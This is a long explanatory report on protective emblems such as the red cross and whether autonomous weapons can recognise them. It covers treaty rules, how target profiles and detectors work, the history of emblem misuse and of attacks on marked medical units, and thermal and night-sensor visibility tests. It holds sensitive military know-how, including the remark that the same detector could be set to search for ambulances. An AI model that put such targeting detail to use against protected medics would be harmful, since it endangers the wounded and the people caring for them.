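# Machine-readable protective markings and autonomous targeting systems

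## Protective emblems and weapons that choose their own targets

A protective emblem is a treaty sign which shows that an enemy may not attack the person, vehicle or building bearing it. The red cross is the best known. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The emblems' designers intended them for human readers such as gunners, pilots and infantry, who could see a cross and knew what it meant. Autonomous weapons use sensors and software instead, and it is far from settled whether they can recognize the existing emblems reliably or need new ones.

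Suppose an army ambulance with a red cross on its roof is driving two wounded soldiers away from the front. A loitering munition is circling over the road. This small flying weapon patrols an area until its software finds a target, then dives into it. Its operators launched it twenty minutes ago to attack armoured troop carriers. The ambulance is armoured too, and many armies build theirs on the same hull as the troop carrier. The law forbids anyone to attack the ambulance, but the munition may still do so if its camera can't resolve the cross from that height or if nobody trained its software to look for one. Protective markings therefore raise legal questions about which signs exist, who may use them and what an attacker owes to their bearers. They also raise engineering questions, because how well a sign works depends on the sensor and software that must recognise it.

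### The emblems and their bearers

Before the red cross existed, armies marked their medical services with white flags, white armbands or the caduceus. Few people knew these signs and soldiers rarely respected them, according to *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (D'Cunha, 2024), a history by a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An international conference adopted the red cross on white in 1863, and the first Geneva Convention followed a year later. The design reverses the colours of the Swiss flag. It is plain partly because people in a war had to be able to reproduce it quickly with whatever they had to hand, but this also makes it easy for anyone to copy.

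Six emblems matter today. The treaties have no single term that covers all six, so "protective emblem" is a convenient name for them.

| Emblem | Appearance | Who or what may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross, red crescent, red crystal | A cross, a crescent or a square frame standing on one corner, in red on white | Military medical services and chaplains, hospital ships, civilian hospitals with state authorisation, the ICRC, and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies doing medical work for the armed forces |
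| Blue shield | A pointed shield in blue and white | Cultural property such as monuments, museums and archives, and the people who look after it, under the 1954 Hague Convention |
| Civil defence sign | An equilateral blue triangle on an orange ground | Civil defence organisations, with their staff, buildings and equipment, and civilian shelters |
| Dangerous-forces sign | Three bright orange circles of equal size in a row | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations |

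The rules are more detailed than a table can show, and some of the details matter for software. The ICRC's *Emblem*, a collection of the treaty articles, includes the rule that permanent medical staff wear a stamped armlet on the left arm, while soldiers with part-time medical duties wear a miniature version, and only during those duties. Hospital ships are white all over, with dark red crosses as large as possible on the hull and the horizontal surfaces. A national Red Cross society may also use the cross in wartime for its other activities, such as welfare work, but then the sign confers no protection, must be comparatively small, and may not appear on armlets or roofs. A person who knows the rule can tell the two uses apart by size and position, but software that has learned only the shape would classify both uses the same way.

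People and objects are protected because of what they are and do, not because they carry one of these signs. The technical rules on marking are in Annex I to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 1 of the amended text, reproduced in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), states that the rules "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection". The clearest example is civilian hospitals, which the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids attacking in any circumstances. Under the same article, they carry the emblem only if the state authorises it. A hospital is therefore still protected if its government never authorised the emblem or if shelling has destroyed the sign.

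If software detects a red cross on a roof, there is therefore good reason to think the building is protected, but failing to detect one is not evidence of the building's status either way. Programming a weapon to treat the absence of an emblem as permission to attack would reverse the rule. Detecting an emblem is not conclusive either, because a hospital can lose its protection because of how people use it, and some emblems are fake.

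### From activation to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, is probably the most careful short account of how autonomous weapons work. An operator chooses an area and a period, and activates a weapon that carries a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The profile might consist of the shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel of a type of military vehicle. The weapon's sensor then gathers readings, which can be of light, heat, movement, weight, sound or radio emissions. In a weapon with a camera, a detector (software that finds and labels objects in sensor data) processes the images and gives each label a confidence score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.91". Other software compares the result with the target profile. If the match is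 good enough, the weapon engages (fires, dives or explodes) without anyone confirming the choice. The operator does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

A weapon that chooses its own targets need not use artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a weight as its target profile.

A protective emblem affects targeting only if the weapon's detector has a label for it and a rule gives that label priority over a match with the target profile. Paint on the roof of an ambulance changes neither the shape of the hull nor the heat of the engine, so if the profile consists of shape and heat, the marked ambulance and the unmarked troop carrier match it equally well. The ICRC describes a related problem that doesn't involve emblems, in which a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have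 taken over is quite likely to strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Some systems that people often call autonomous do not meet this definition. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, chooses the target and steers. With terminal guidance, an operator chooses the target and software keeps the weapon locked on to it for the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Decision-support software recommends targets to staff, who decide what to attack and with which weapon. The ICRC excludes terminal guidance and decision support from its definition because a person chooses the target in both.

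Piloted drones are widely used in the war in Ukraine, and they hit ambulances. In July 2026, a first-person-view (FPV) drone attacked an ambulance of the Maltese charity MOAS that was evacuating a critically injured soldier (The Malta Independent, *MOAS ambulance attacked by Russian drone while evacuating critically injured Ukrainian soldier*, 2026). In October, regional prosecutors announced that FPV strikes on ambulances and an apartment building in Kramatorsk had killed one person and injured four (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian drones strike apartment building and ambulance in Kramatorsk*, 2026). A machine-readable marking does little to stop a pilot who sees an ambulance and attacks it anyway.

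Navies and armies have used autonomous weapons for years, but only for a narrow range of tasks. These weapons include guns and vehicle defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. By the ICRC's account, most autonomous weapons attack only things like missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in, though mines are a harmful exception.

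On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had picked its final target itself, and The New York Times published their findings in August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, an operator presumably programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software looks for an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. This drone hit a wall before reaching its target, and the debris killed the three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same findings.

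The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day gave off no radio signals. This rules out radio control but does not show that the drones chose their targets. A pilot can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need an antenna either. An outside researcher told the newspaper that the Nvidia minicomputers inside were the best evidence of experiments with AI. However, these are cheap general-purpose parts that are easy to find on resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*), and they would work just as well for terminal guidance or for navigation by terrain images. The claim about target selection therefore rests mostly on the code, which was unencrypted and which Ukrainian experts say contained the types of target that the drone was trained to attack. Those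 experts belong to one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones. Still, the account is consistent and fits what both armies are openly trying to do. Meduza reports that machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only for terminal guidance, that Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

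Most civilian objects, such as petrol stations, have no protective emblem. They are protected simply because they are not military objectives, and better markings would not help them.

### What the law asks of the user

The law of armed conflict binds people, not software. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians, civilian objects or anyone hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender). The rules on precautions require them to do everything feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Medical units also have special protection, so even an ambulance that belongs to the enemy's army is off limits.

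A soldier with a rifle can apply these rules to the person in the sights, but the user of an autonomous weapon activates it before knowing exactly what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that the user has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins at activation or only when the weapon selects a target; the ICRC says activation. It also holds that a technical feature of the weapon does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. If that is right, an emblem detector, however accurate, would help commanders but would not relieve them of making this judgement.

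To make that judgement possible, the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and armoured personnel carriers, in situations where no civilians are present. These limits would spare many civilians but do much less for army ambulances, which may look just like personnel carriers and which work in places that civilians have left. Even if states adopted all these limits, a machine-readable marking would matter most to military medics.

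### Passive and active markings

Painted crosses, flags and armlets are passive markings. They transmit nothing, so the attacker has to detect them with a sensor and recognise them with software. An active marking sends out its own signal.

In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, Annex I lets states make an emblem of materials that technical instruments can recognise, and says the red paint should go over a black primer so that infrared devices can detect it. Medical units and transports may add what the treaty calls distinctive signals, such as a flashing blue light, a radio message with their position and intended route, or a radar transponder code. For the civil defence and dangerous-forces signs, the annex provides only for lighting and detectable materials. It also invites states to agree on further signals and to take advantage of new technology, so a marking made for machines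 would continue the treaty's approach.

Paint needs no power and works on any camera that can see it, but it fails in darkness, under mud or at a bad angle. A radio signal reaches further and can carry much more information, but it does not protect an ambulance from a munition that has a camera and no receiver. It also reveals the ambulance's position to everyone who listens, including people who have no intention of respecting its protection. The ICRC's proposed digital emblem, a machine-readable statement that an asset is protected, is active in a broad sense, but D'Cunha describes it as a sign for computers and data, meant to shield them from cyber operations. Its designers did not intend it to protect vehicles from munitions.

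### Four questions for any marking

A marking can protect an ambulance only if four conditions are met. The first is that the weapon can sense the marking. The cross must cover enough pixels or stand out in infrared, or the munition must carry a receiver tuned to the right frequency. The second is that the weapon's software recognises the marking. A detector can fail to report a genuine marking, an error called a miss, even when the cross is plainly visible in the image.

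A protective emblem may be false, because the enemy can paint crosses too. Hiding fighters behind one in order to kill is perfidy, which the law prohibits, but the prohibition does not help software tell a true cross from a false one. Even when a weapon recognises an emblem, it will hold fire only if somebody has programmed it to do so and accepted that there will be false vetoes, cases where the system wrongly reports protection and so withholds a lawful attack. If engineers lower the confidence score at which the detector reports an emblem, it will miss fewer real ones but report more that are not there.

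The four steps form a chain, so the chances multiply. Write *s* for the probability that the weapon senses a genuine marking, *r* for the probability that it then recognises it, *t* that it accepts it as genuine, and *a* that it holds fire as a result. The probability that the marking saves the ambulance is

*P* = *s* × *r* × *t* × *a*

If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), *P* would be about 66 per cent, and the marking would fail for roughly one ambulance in three. Better recognition software that raised *r* to 99 per cent would increase *P* only to about 72 per cent. If the armed force has not programmed the weapon to hold fire when it recognises a marking, *a* is zero and so is *P*, however good the paint, camera and detector are.

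## How protective emblems have been abused, attacked and hidden

Soldiers have been able to recognise the red cross for more than 160 years, but it has often failed to protect people. Some armed forces have used it as a disguise, others have seen it clearly and attacked, and medics who expected an attack have covered it up. Better recognition software would not solve any of these problems.

### One sign for all armies

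The medical signs that armies used before the red cross were little known, and D'Cunha points out that nobody regulated their use and they signified no particular legal protection. The committee that later became the ICRC wanted a single sign instead. According to the ICRC's *Study on the Use of the Emblems* (2011), it had to be simple, identifiable from a distance, known to everyone and the same for friend and foe. The Geneva Convention of 1864 adopted the red cross as that sign and attached a legal duty to it.

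The red cross was the only protective emblem for little more than a decade. In the late 1870s the Ottoman Empire, at war with Russia, announced that it would use a red crescent but promised to respect the red cross used by the other side. Treaties recognised the crescent in 1929 and the red crystal in 2005. Each state chooses one emblem for its medical services, but the 2005 protocol allows those services to switch temporarily to another if that could protect them better. A weapon's software therefore has to be able to identify all three, since the enemy's nationality does not determine which one an ambulance will carry.

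### Abuse

The ICRC calls every breach of the rules on the emblem "misuse" and divides it into three forms. Imitation is the use of a sign that people may confuse with the emblem because of its shape or colour. Improper use covers rightful users who display the emblem in the wrong way, and pharmacists, private doctors, charities and anyone else who displays it without the right to. This unauthorised display is commonly called usurpation. Perfidious use is the use of the emblem in an armed conflict to protect combatants or military equipment during hostile acts. It is a war crime if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury.

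Improper use gets less attention than perfidy, but it can do a lot of damage. The Ukrainian Red Cross complains that illegal use of the emblem has increased during the war and endangers the army's medics, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *URCS*. A volunteer who paints a red cross on a van full of donated boots may mean no harm, but doing so gives the enemy a reason to doubt other vehicles that carry the emblem. Commanders must control how their own medical services use the emblem, but Chatham House notes that the treaties don't expressly say who supervises civilian medical services. It adds that guidance offers little on how to stop abuse while it is happening, and that armed forces have sometimes approved improper use themselves.

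The oldest serious disputes are about hospital ships. In October 1914 the Royal Navy seized the German hospital ship *Ophelia* in the North Sea. Germany said she had been looking for survivors of a naval battle. A British prize court decided that she was a signalling ship, partly because she carried far more signal flares than a hospital ship needed and her crew had thrown papers overboard. Germany accused Britain of moving troops and munitions in hospital ships, which Britain denied. In early 1917 Germany announced that it would no longer respect hospital ships in parts of the Channel and the North Sea. In June 1918 a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship in Canadian service, and 234 people died. Her attackers suspected that she was carrying American airmen, but there were none aboard.

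The case of the Japanese hospital ship *Tachibana Maru* is much less doubtful. American destroyers stopped the ship in August 1945, and the boarding party found about 1,500 able-bodied soldiers posing as patients, with weapons in boxes marked with red crosses. The law of naval warfare lets a belligerent stop and search a hospital ship, so the Americans could check whether the ship was being misused. A loitering munition cannot search an ambulance, so it has to accept or reject the marking from the air, within seconds.

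Colombia's Operation Jaque is the best-known modern case of emblem misuse. In July 2008 Colombian soldiers posing as staff of an invented humanitarian organisation landed by helicopter among FARC guerrillas and flew out fifteen hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt. They captured two guerrillas and fired no shots. Two weeks later President Álvaro Uribe acknowledged that one of the soldiers had worn the red cross. He said the man had been nervous and had acted against orders, and he apologised to the ICRC. In August Colombian television broadcast footage showing the emblem on display before the operation began, which made his account hard to believe. The ICRC publicly deplored the misuse. Nobody died and few people objected to the result, but news of the operation showed armed groups that a helicopter crew member wearing a red cross bib might be a soldier.

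On 30 January 2024, security cameras filmed about a dozen armed people walking through Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. Some wore medical scrubs or white coats and others were dressed as Palestinian civilians, but the disguises did not involve a treaty emblem. They shot three men dead. Israel acknowledged carrying out the raid and said that the three were militants hiding in the hospital, one of whom was planning an attack. Hamas claimed one of the dead as a member and Islamic Jihad the other two. The hospital said that the men had been asleep and that one was a patient with paralysis. Independent experts appointed by the United Nations said that the killings might amount to war crimes, and raised perfidy in particular.

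In August 2025 the Israeli military announced that an airstrike in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, had killed five armed men beside a vehicle with the logo of World Central Kitchen, an American food charity. The military said the men wore yellow vests and had used the logo to avoid attack. The charity confirmed that the vehicle had nothing to do with it and condemned people who pose as aid workers. Its statement confirms that the logo was false, but not who the men were or what they planned to do. Ynetnews' *IDF kills 5 Hamas terrorists posing as World Central Kitchen aid workers* says they belonged to Hamas, while Long War Journal's *IDF targets terrorists disguised as aid workers* reports that no group had claimed them by the day of the announcement. Al Jazeera described the vehicle as civilian and published a video of what seems to be the same strike, in which a second missile lands while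 a crowd stands near the burning wreck.

Treaties fix the design of the red cross and restrict its use, but no treaty does this for an aid group's logo. The logo only indicates that the people beside it are probably civilians, who are protected anyway. Copies of it endanger real aid workers most. In April 2024, Israeli drones struck a marked World Central Kitchen convoy and killed seven of the charity's workers. A weapon trained to spare people displaying aid logos would have to handle hundreds of designs that anyone can print on a vest.

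### Attacks on marked units

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. On 30 December its aircraft bombed a Swedish Red Cross field hospital at Melka Dida in the south, killing a Swedish medic and many patients. Italy presented the raid as a reprisal for the killing of a captured airman and also accused the Ethiopians of abusing the emblem. As with the hospital ships in 1917, the attacker used an accusation of abuse to help excuse an attack on people who had not abused the emblem.

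The attack that is hardest to explain as a mistake came on 17 March 1936. According to *Hide and seek*, a web history of the Red Cross in that war, the ICRC delegate Marcel Junod and the pilot, von Rosen, landed an Ethiopian Red Cross aircraft on the Korem plain in the north. They camouflaged it because Italian aircraft had already bombed it twice at Dessie despite its emblems. When Italian aircraft began to bomb the emperor's plane nearby, Junod and von Rosen hurried back and pulled off the camouflage, hoping that the pilots would see the crosses and hold their fire. The Italians attacked the aircraft three times and destroyed it. They made one pass at 30 metres, and Junod's own tests had just shown that a pilot could plainly see the emblem from that height. In terms of the four-step chain, the Italians sensed and recognised the marking, but then either did not believe it or did not care.

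Drones have since made such attacks much more common. On 15 September 2025, a drone hit a clearly marked Ukrainian Red Cross vehicle in the Kherson region (Ukrainian Red Cross, 2025). The two staff members inside were returning from a talk on the dangers of mines, and they reached a hospital in the damaged car. In Vilniansk, in the Zaporizhzhia region, an FPV drone flew straight into another of the organisation's vehicles, which was parked while volunteers treated a casualty. Strikes on Kramatorsk in October 2026 hit three ambulances within 25 minutes, according to Zoria's *Three ambulances hit, a woman killed at home* (2026). In Lebanon, an Israeli drone strike in April 2026 damaged Lebanese Red Cross ambulances at the organisation's base in Tyre, according to Arab News' *Attacks on hospitals and medics rising, driven by Middle East conflict* (2026).

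The fullest worldwide count is *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of health and human rights organisations. The research group Insecurity Insight compiles the coalition's data from news reports, other public sources and aid agencies' records. Software finds the reports and trained staff decide which to include. They recorded 2,546 incidents in 33 countries in 2025. Drones carrying explosives were involved in 410 of these, up from 286 in 2024, and those strikes killed 37 health workers and injured 124. The coalition attributes more than 70 per cent of the drone incidents to Russian forces. In Sudan, drone incidents rose from three to 24, and the coalition links most of the 24 to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army.

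In Ukraine the coalition counted 613 incidents in 2025, up from 569 the year before. At least 110 of them affected emergency medical services, up from 81, and the attacks damaged or destroyed at least 114 ambulances. Drone incidents more than doubled to 296, from either 127 or 137 in 2024 (the coalition gives both figures). FPV drones made up nearly a fifth, and their pilots may well have seen what they were hitting. Others were long-range drones such as the Geran-2, which usually flies to stored coordinates. It's possible that nobody looked at the target in those attacks, in which case no marking could have helped.

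An incident in these figures is one event at one place and time, so a strike that burns three ambulances counts once. Incidents include threats, looting, arrests and obstruction as well as bombings, and they include damage to clinics from blasts aimed at other buildings. The figure of 2,546 is therefore not the number of deliberate attacks on hospitals. The coalition believes its count misses many incidents, because fewer people are left to report them where clinics have closed and aid agencies have withdrawn.

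The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a separate list of only the attacks it has verified. For 2025 it lists 1,385 attacks in 19 countries, little more than half the coalition's total. The two lists are much closer for Ukraine, where WHO verified 582 attacks that year, according to Yeni Şafak's *WHO warns attacks on Ukraine health system increasing*. WHO's count for Ukraine rose by nearly 20 per cent to the highest of any year of the war, according to UN Ukraine's *Attacks on Ukraine's health care increased by 20% in 2025* (2026). The coalition's count rose by about 8 per cent and was well below its 2022 figure of 969. Attacks in Ukraine therefore seem to have increased from 2024 to 2025, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

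By 8 May 2026, WHO (2026) had verified another 186 attacks on health care in Ukraine since the start of the year. They killed 15 people, nearly four times as many as in the same period of 2025. About a fifth of the attacks WHO has recorded there since 2022 hit ambulances or other health vehicles, and nearly one in three of those vehicle attacks caused casualties.

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Rodion Miroshnik, an ambassador-at-large at the Russian foreign ministry, alleged in November that Ukrainian forces had attacked 115 ambulances in Russia since the start of 2026, according to RT's *Мирошник* (2026). RT is a state broadcaster, and an official's total without a list of cases is weaker evidence than either of the other two counts, though the claim may still be true. The coalition attributes more than 95 per cent of the incidents in Ukraine to Russian forces, but it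 also recorded Ukrainian attacks on health care inside Russia.

Insecurity Insight's staff code who did what to whom, where, when and with what weapon, but not whether the target displayed an emblem. All these figures therefore mix hospitals with a cross on the roof, pharmacies that never had one and medics in plain camouflage, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

### Concealment

In Ethiopia, staff at the Swedish and British field hospitals came to believe that Italian pilots were looking for their crosses, so they covered the crosses and tents with branches. The British hospital also moved into a cave that Emperor Haile Selassie had recommended. According to *Hide and seek*, the ICRC's delegates first asked the hospitals to keep the emblem and make it more prominent, because they feared that if medical services gave it up in this war, they would give it up in later ones too. The hospitals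 only partly complied. They had reason to trust a cave more than the emblem, since one had protected another field hospital from an air raid in January.

Hiding the emblem is legal, and a unit that covers its crosses keeps its protection. The ICRC strongly recommends displaying the emblem but finds no absolute obligation to do so. An enemy who cannot recognise an ambulance may attack it in good faith. A commander may also remove the cross from an ambulance and use the vehicle to carry ammunition, but the vehicle then becomes a lawful target. Painting a cross on an ammunition truck to shield it from attack is a violation.

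Armies had rules for hiding protective emblems long before drones. Several large red crosses in a wood suggest that a brigade is nearby, so a commander may want to hide them even if he fully trusts the enemy to respect them. NATO's medical doctrine records that Germany reserves the right to camouflage or remove emblems on the order of commanders at brigade level or above. This leaves the decision to someone senior enough to weigh the safety of the whole force against that of the medics.

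Concealment has become routine for medics in Ukraine. The journalist and filmmaker Simon Olsen spent periods with evacuation teams on one part of the front between June 2023 and August 2024. In *Medical Evacuation Operations in Ukraine*, Olsen describes a move from protection through identification to "protection through concealment". Olsen writes that medics began the war in bright ambulances and red gear but gave up both because Russian forces were deliberately targeting them. Most now wear the same camouflage as combat troops. They have repainted their ambulances green, park them under nets and fit the vehicles that go closest to the fighting with covers that hide their heat. Some of those vehicles are Strykers and M113s, which armies also use to carry infantry.

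Concealment delays care for the wounded. Crews leave the forward positions mainly at night, and field hospitals have moved back to about 100 kilometres from the front for fear of attack. Olsen reports that evacuation can take up to 72 hours, compared with a NATO standard of six.

Some medical workers still choose to be recognisable. Doctors Without Borders keeps its usual clothing as a matter of principle, according to Olsen. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* describes a Ukrainian paramedic, Inna Lytvynenko, who wears a bright orange vest on call-outs so that people recognise her at once. The Kyiv Independent's *Drone warfare is tragically transforming humanitarian aid* reports that some aid organisations have removed the markings from their vehicles' roofs or from the vehicles altogether, while the head of the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) in Ukraine still considers high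 visibility the best way to declare who you are.

In *Transferable military medical lessons from the Russo-Ukraine war*, Britain's Surgeon General and two colleagues wrote that planners had assumed the Geneva Conventions and the red cross would protect forward field hospitals in a war between states, and that Russia had shown otherwise (Hodgetts, Naumann and Bowley, 2023). They suggest "disguise, deception and dispersal", with wards in basements and underground car parks. If NATO's medical services plan to hide, proponents of a machine-readable emblem will have to persuade them to become visible again.

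### Does the emblem attract fire?

Many medics believe that the cross attracts attacks. In International Business Times' *Ukraine Army Medics 'Primary Targets Of Russian Snipers' Despite Geneva Convention Protection*, the combat medic Andrii Sichka said he removes "all crosses and all chevrons" before going forward because Russian snipers look for medics first. In TASS's *Ukraine targets medics and journalists as priorities*, a Russian military doctor describes taking the same precaution because Ukrainian forces target medics, and says they do so because a unit that loses its medic loses many more of its wounded. TASS is a state agency with an interest in the story, but the doctor's account matches Sichka's from the opposing side. The British military site Wavell Room (2022) compared the red cross to a bullseye and recalled that doctors in rebel-held northern Syria had stopped giving the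 United Nations the locations of their hospitals because sharing them had not stopped the attacks.

This testimony is good evidence of what medics fear and do, but much weaker evidence of what the emblem causes. A medic under fire rarely knows whether the sniper saw a cross, saw someone kneeling over a casualty, or was shooting at everybody. Ambulances also drive to places where something has just exploded, and most of the attacks on Ukrainian emergency crews in 2025 came during rescue work or in "double taps", second strikes on the same spot. Those crews would have been in danger in any vehicle. The Kyiv Independent quotes another medic who says that Russian troops send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation" on the radio, which they could do whether or not the vehicle is marked.

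A proper test would compare the number of attacks per thousand trips for marked and unmarked ambulances on similar roads in the same weeks. A higher rate for marked ambulances would mean that the emblem increases the danger, and a lower rate would mean that it still protects them. Equal rates would suggest that attackers ignore it. The counts for 2025 and 2026 give neither rate. At least 67 of the 87 health workers killed in Ukraine in 2025 were military medics, and if Olsen's observations still held that year, most of them were probably wearing camouflage without a visible cross. If so, their deaths are awkward for the bullseye theory, because no emblem attracted the attackers. But this does not show that crosses are harmless, since there may be more unmarked medics than marked ones near the front.

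The closest thing to a measurement concerns notification, where an aid group tells both armies about a mission in advance. OCHA recorded 268 violent incidents against aid workers or their equipment in 2024 and 2025 when its notification system was not in use, and only two since 2015 when it was. These counts mean little without the number of missions in each group. If notification had no effect and one mission in a hundred used it, we would expect about 2.7 incidents among the notified missions, close to what OCHA found. If half of all missions used it, we would expect 268, so a count of two would suggest a large protective effect. The system also needs at least three days' notice, which excludes emergency call-outs, probably the most dangerous trips. The figures concern advance notice rather than the emblem, since vehicles in both groups may have carried markings.

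The emblem often fails to protect medics in Ukraine, but nobody has shown that it raises their risk. Removing it can still be sensible. If a drone pilot attacks every vehicle on a road, a white van with a red cross is easier to spot than a green one, which leaves its crew worse off whether or not the pilot is targeting medics. Concealment doesn't guarantee safety either. The Tullman Family Office publicised a reported drone strike on a dark green ambulance 25 to 30 kilometres from the front, although the ambulance's flashing blue lights made it easier to see.

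Medics who think this way will be wary of a marking that machines can read from further away, in the dark and without a pilot's attention. If one army's munitions use a detector to spare ambulances, another army could use the same detector to search for them. It would only have to move the red cross from the list of things to avoid to the target profile.

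## What cameras and thermal sensors can see of a painted emblem

Before software can recognise a red cross, the weapon's sensor has to record a difference between the red and the white. A colour camera does this easily in daylight and at short range. Many drones and munitions also carry sensors for use at night, and some of those record no difference between red and white paint. The chance that the weapon senses the marking is *s* in the four-step chain, and people have been measuring it on and off since 1936.

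### What each sensor measures

A visible-light camera measures the sunlight or lamplight that a surface reflects, at wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). White paint reflects all of that range and red paint reflects mostly the longer wavelengths, so the contrast between them is strong.

An image intensifier is the tube inside most night-vision goggles. It amplifies faint light 5,000 to 10,000 times and shows the result in a single colour, usually dull green, according to *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990). Intensifiers also respond to near infrared, the wavelengths just beyond red that people can't see. Many red paints reflect near infrared about as well as white paint does, so a red cross can fade into its white background even when the picture is bright.

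A thermal camera needs no visible light. Everything at ordinary temperatures gives off infrared radiation at much longer wavelengths than visible light, and the camera measures how much arrives from each direction. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, gives the band as 8 to 14 micrometres, but other thermal cameras use 3 to 5 micrometres.

A radar seeker, which some anti-tank and anti-ship missiles carry, sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The echo's delay gives the target's distance, its change in frequency gives the speed, and its strength depends on the target's size, shape and material. A coat of paint a fraction of a millimetre thick barely changes the echo, so a painted cross on a steel roof is invisible to radar at any range. A medical vehicle has to transmit a signal to be identified as medical on radar.

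### Why the cross disappears in a thermal image

The radiation that a thermal camera receives from a surface has two parts. The surface emits some of it, and reflects the rest from its surroundings. To a fair approximation the total is proportional to

*εT*⁴ + (1 − *ε*)*B*⁴

where *T* is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, *B* is the apparent temperature of whatever it reflects (for a roof, mostly the sky), and *ε* is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the material emits. Colour does not appear in the formula. Ordinary paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 or more in the thermal band, whether they are red or white. If both parts of the emblem have the same temperature as well, both terms match and the camera records a plain rectangle.

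Red paint absorbs more sunlight than white, so on a bright afternoon the cross may be a few degrees warmer than its background and appear faintly in a thermal image. After dark, when armies depend most on thermal cameras, the two temperatures even out.

### The tests of 1936 and 1989

Junod and von Rosen made their test flights over Ethiopia early in 1936, during an argument about whether Italian airmen could see the emblem at all. A flag measuring 9 metres on each side was clearly visible from 2,200 metres up, according to an ICRC study of its archives. A 1-metre emblem on an aeroplane's wing disappeared at 400 to 500 metres, and a 60-centimetre emblem on a lorry disappeared at 200 metres.

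In March 1936, Italian officials told a visiting ICRC delegation that emblems were difficult to identify from the air. These figures cast doubt on that claim. Earlier that month, on 4 March, the Italian air force had bombed a British field hospital on the Korem plain that had laid out two flags, 10 and 14 metres on a side. Italian airmen had identified the hospital's emblem several days before the attack.

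Cauderay, who handled marking and identification at the ICRC, ran a much larger series of tests between June 1989 and April 1990 with help from the Swiss army. On 27 June 1989, in fair weather with light haze, observers looked at flags on roofs and lawns with the naked eye as they flew further away, at an angle of about 20 degrees. They could no longer recognise the 5-metre flag at 3,000 metres, and could no longer see the 10-metre flag at 5,000. They could not see the 1-metre cross on an ambulance even at 1,000 metres, the shortest distance they tried. Cauderay adds that weather this good occurs on only about one day in five. A red crescent was also much harder to recognise than a cross of the same size, although the two are supposed to be treated alike.

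In a trial at sea off Weymouth, observers recognised 2-metre crosses on a lifeboat up to about 700 metres away but not beyond 900. Observers on the ground could identify soldiers' armbands, tabards and helmets with certainty only at 100 metres. The results from 1936 and 1989 fit a rough rule that people stop recognising the emblem at a distance of between 300 and 600 times its width. For the 1-metre cross on a typical ambulance, that distance is a few hundred metres in daylight.

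The night tests took place in rain on 27 September 1989. The ICRC had made eight boards, each 1 metre across, with different combinations of paint and backing. Most of the crosses were recognisable through image intensifiers at 200 metres, but some of the exceptions used materials chosen to be conspicuous. Anyone who chose a marking by its appearance in daylight would therefore probably have picked the wrong one. A board with a fluorescent red cross appeared as a shiny white surface. A fluorescent sticker on an ambulance was invisible at 50 metres, where the ordinary painted crosses on another ambulance were perfectly clear.

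The thermal camera showed none of the crosses. At 50 metres the boards were visible but looked blank, and on the vehicles, heat from the engines obscured the crosses. When the testers tried to warm the boards with the headlights of two vehicles, the camera showed a brighter patch where the beams fell but still no cross. Cauderay was somewhat encouraged only by a separate laboratory test of an emblem with special thermal properties.

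A thermal camera's settings also affect how an emblem appears. An operator can show hot areas as white or as black, and changing the contrast or amplification brings out quite different details of the same scene. Software trained on images from one setting may therefore be given images of the same emblem with its tones reversed.

### What Annex I asks for

The ICRC ran these tests to prepare for a meeting of technical experts in Geneva in August 1990. The experts proposed amendments to Annex I of Additional Protocol I, and the amended version, dated 1993, took effect in March 1994.

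The provisions of Article 5, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, vary in force. The emblem "shall", whenever possible, be visible from as many directions and as far away as possible, particularly from the air. Black primer "should" be used, and detectable materials "may" be used, as may lighting at night or in poor visibility. The annex calls for an emblem "as large as appropriate under the circumstances" but sets no minimum size, and it does not specify a wavelength or a level of contrast.

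In principle, the black primer should make the red cross easier to see, but only with some instruments. Red paint lets part of the near infrared through. A white or metallic layer underneath reflects it, while a black layer absorbs it, so the cross looks dark against the white in an image intensifier. In the 1989 test, the board with red paint over black was among those that showed up best, but so was a board with plain red on white, so the test does not show that the primer was necessary.

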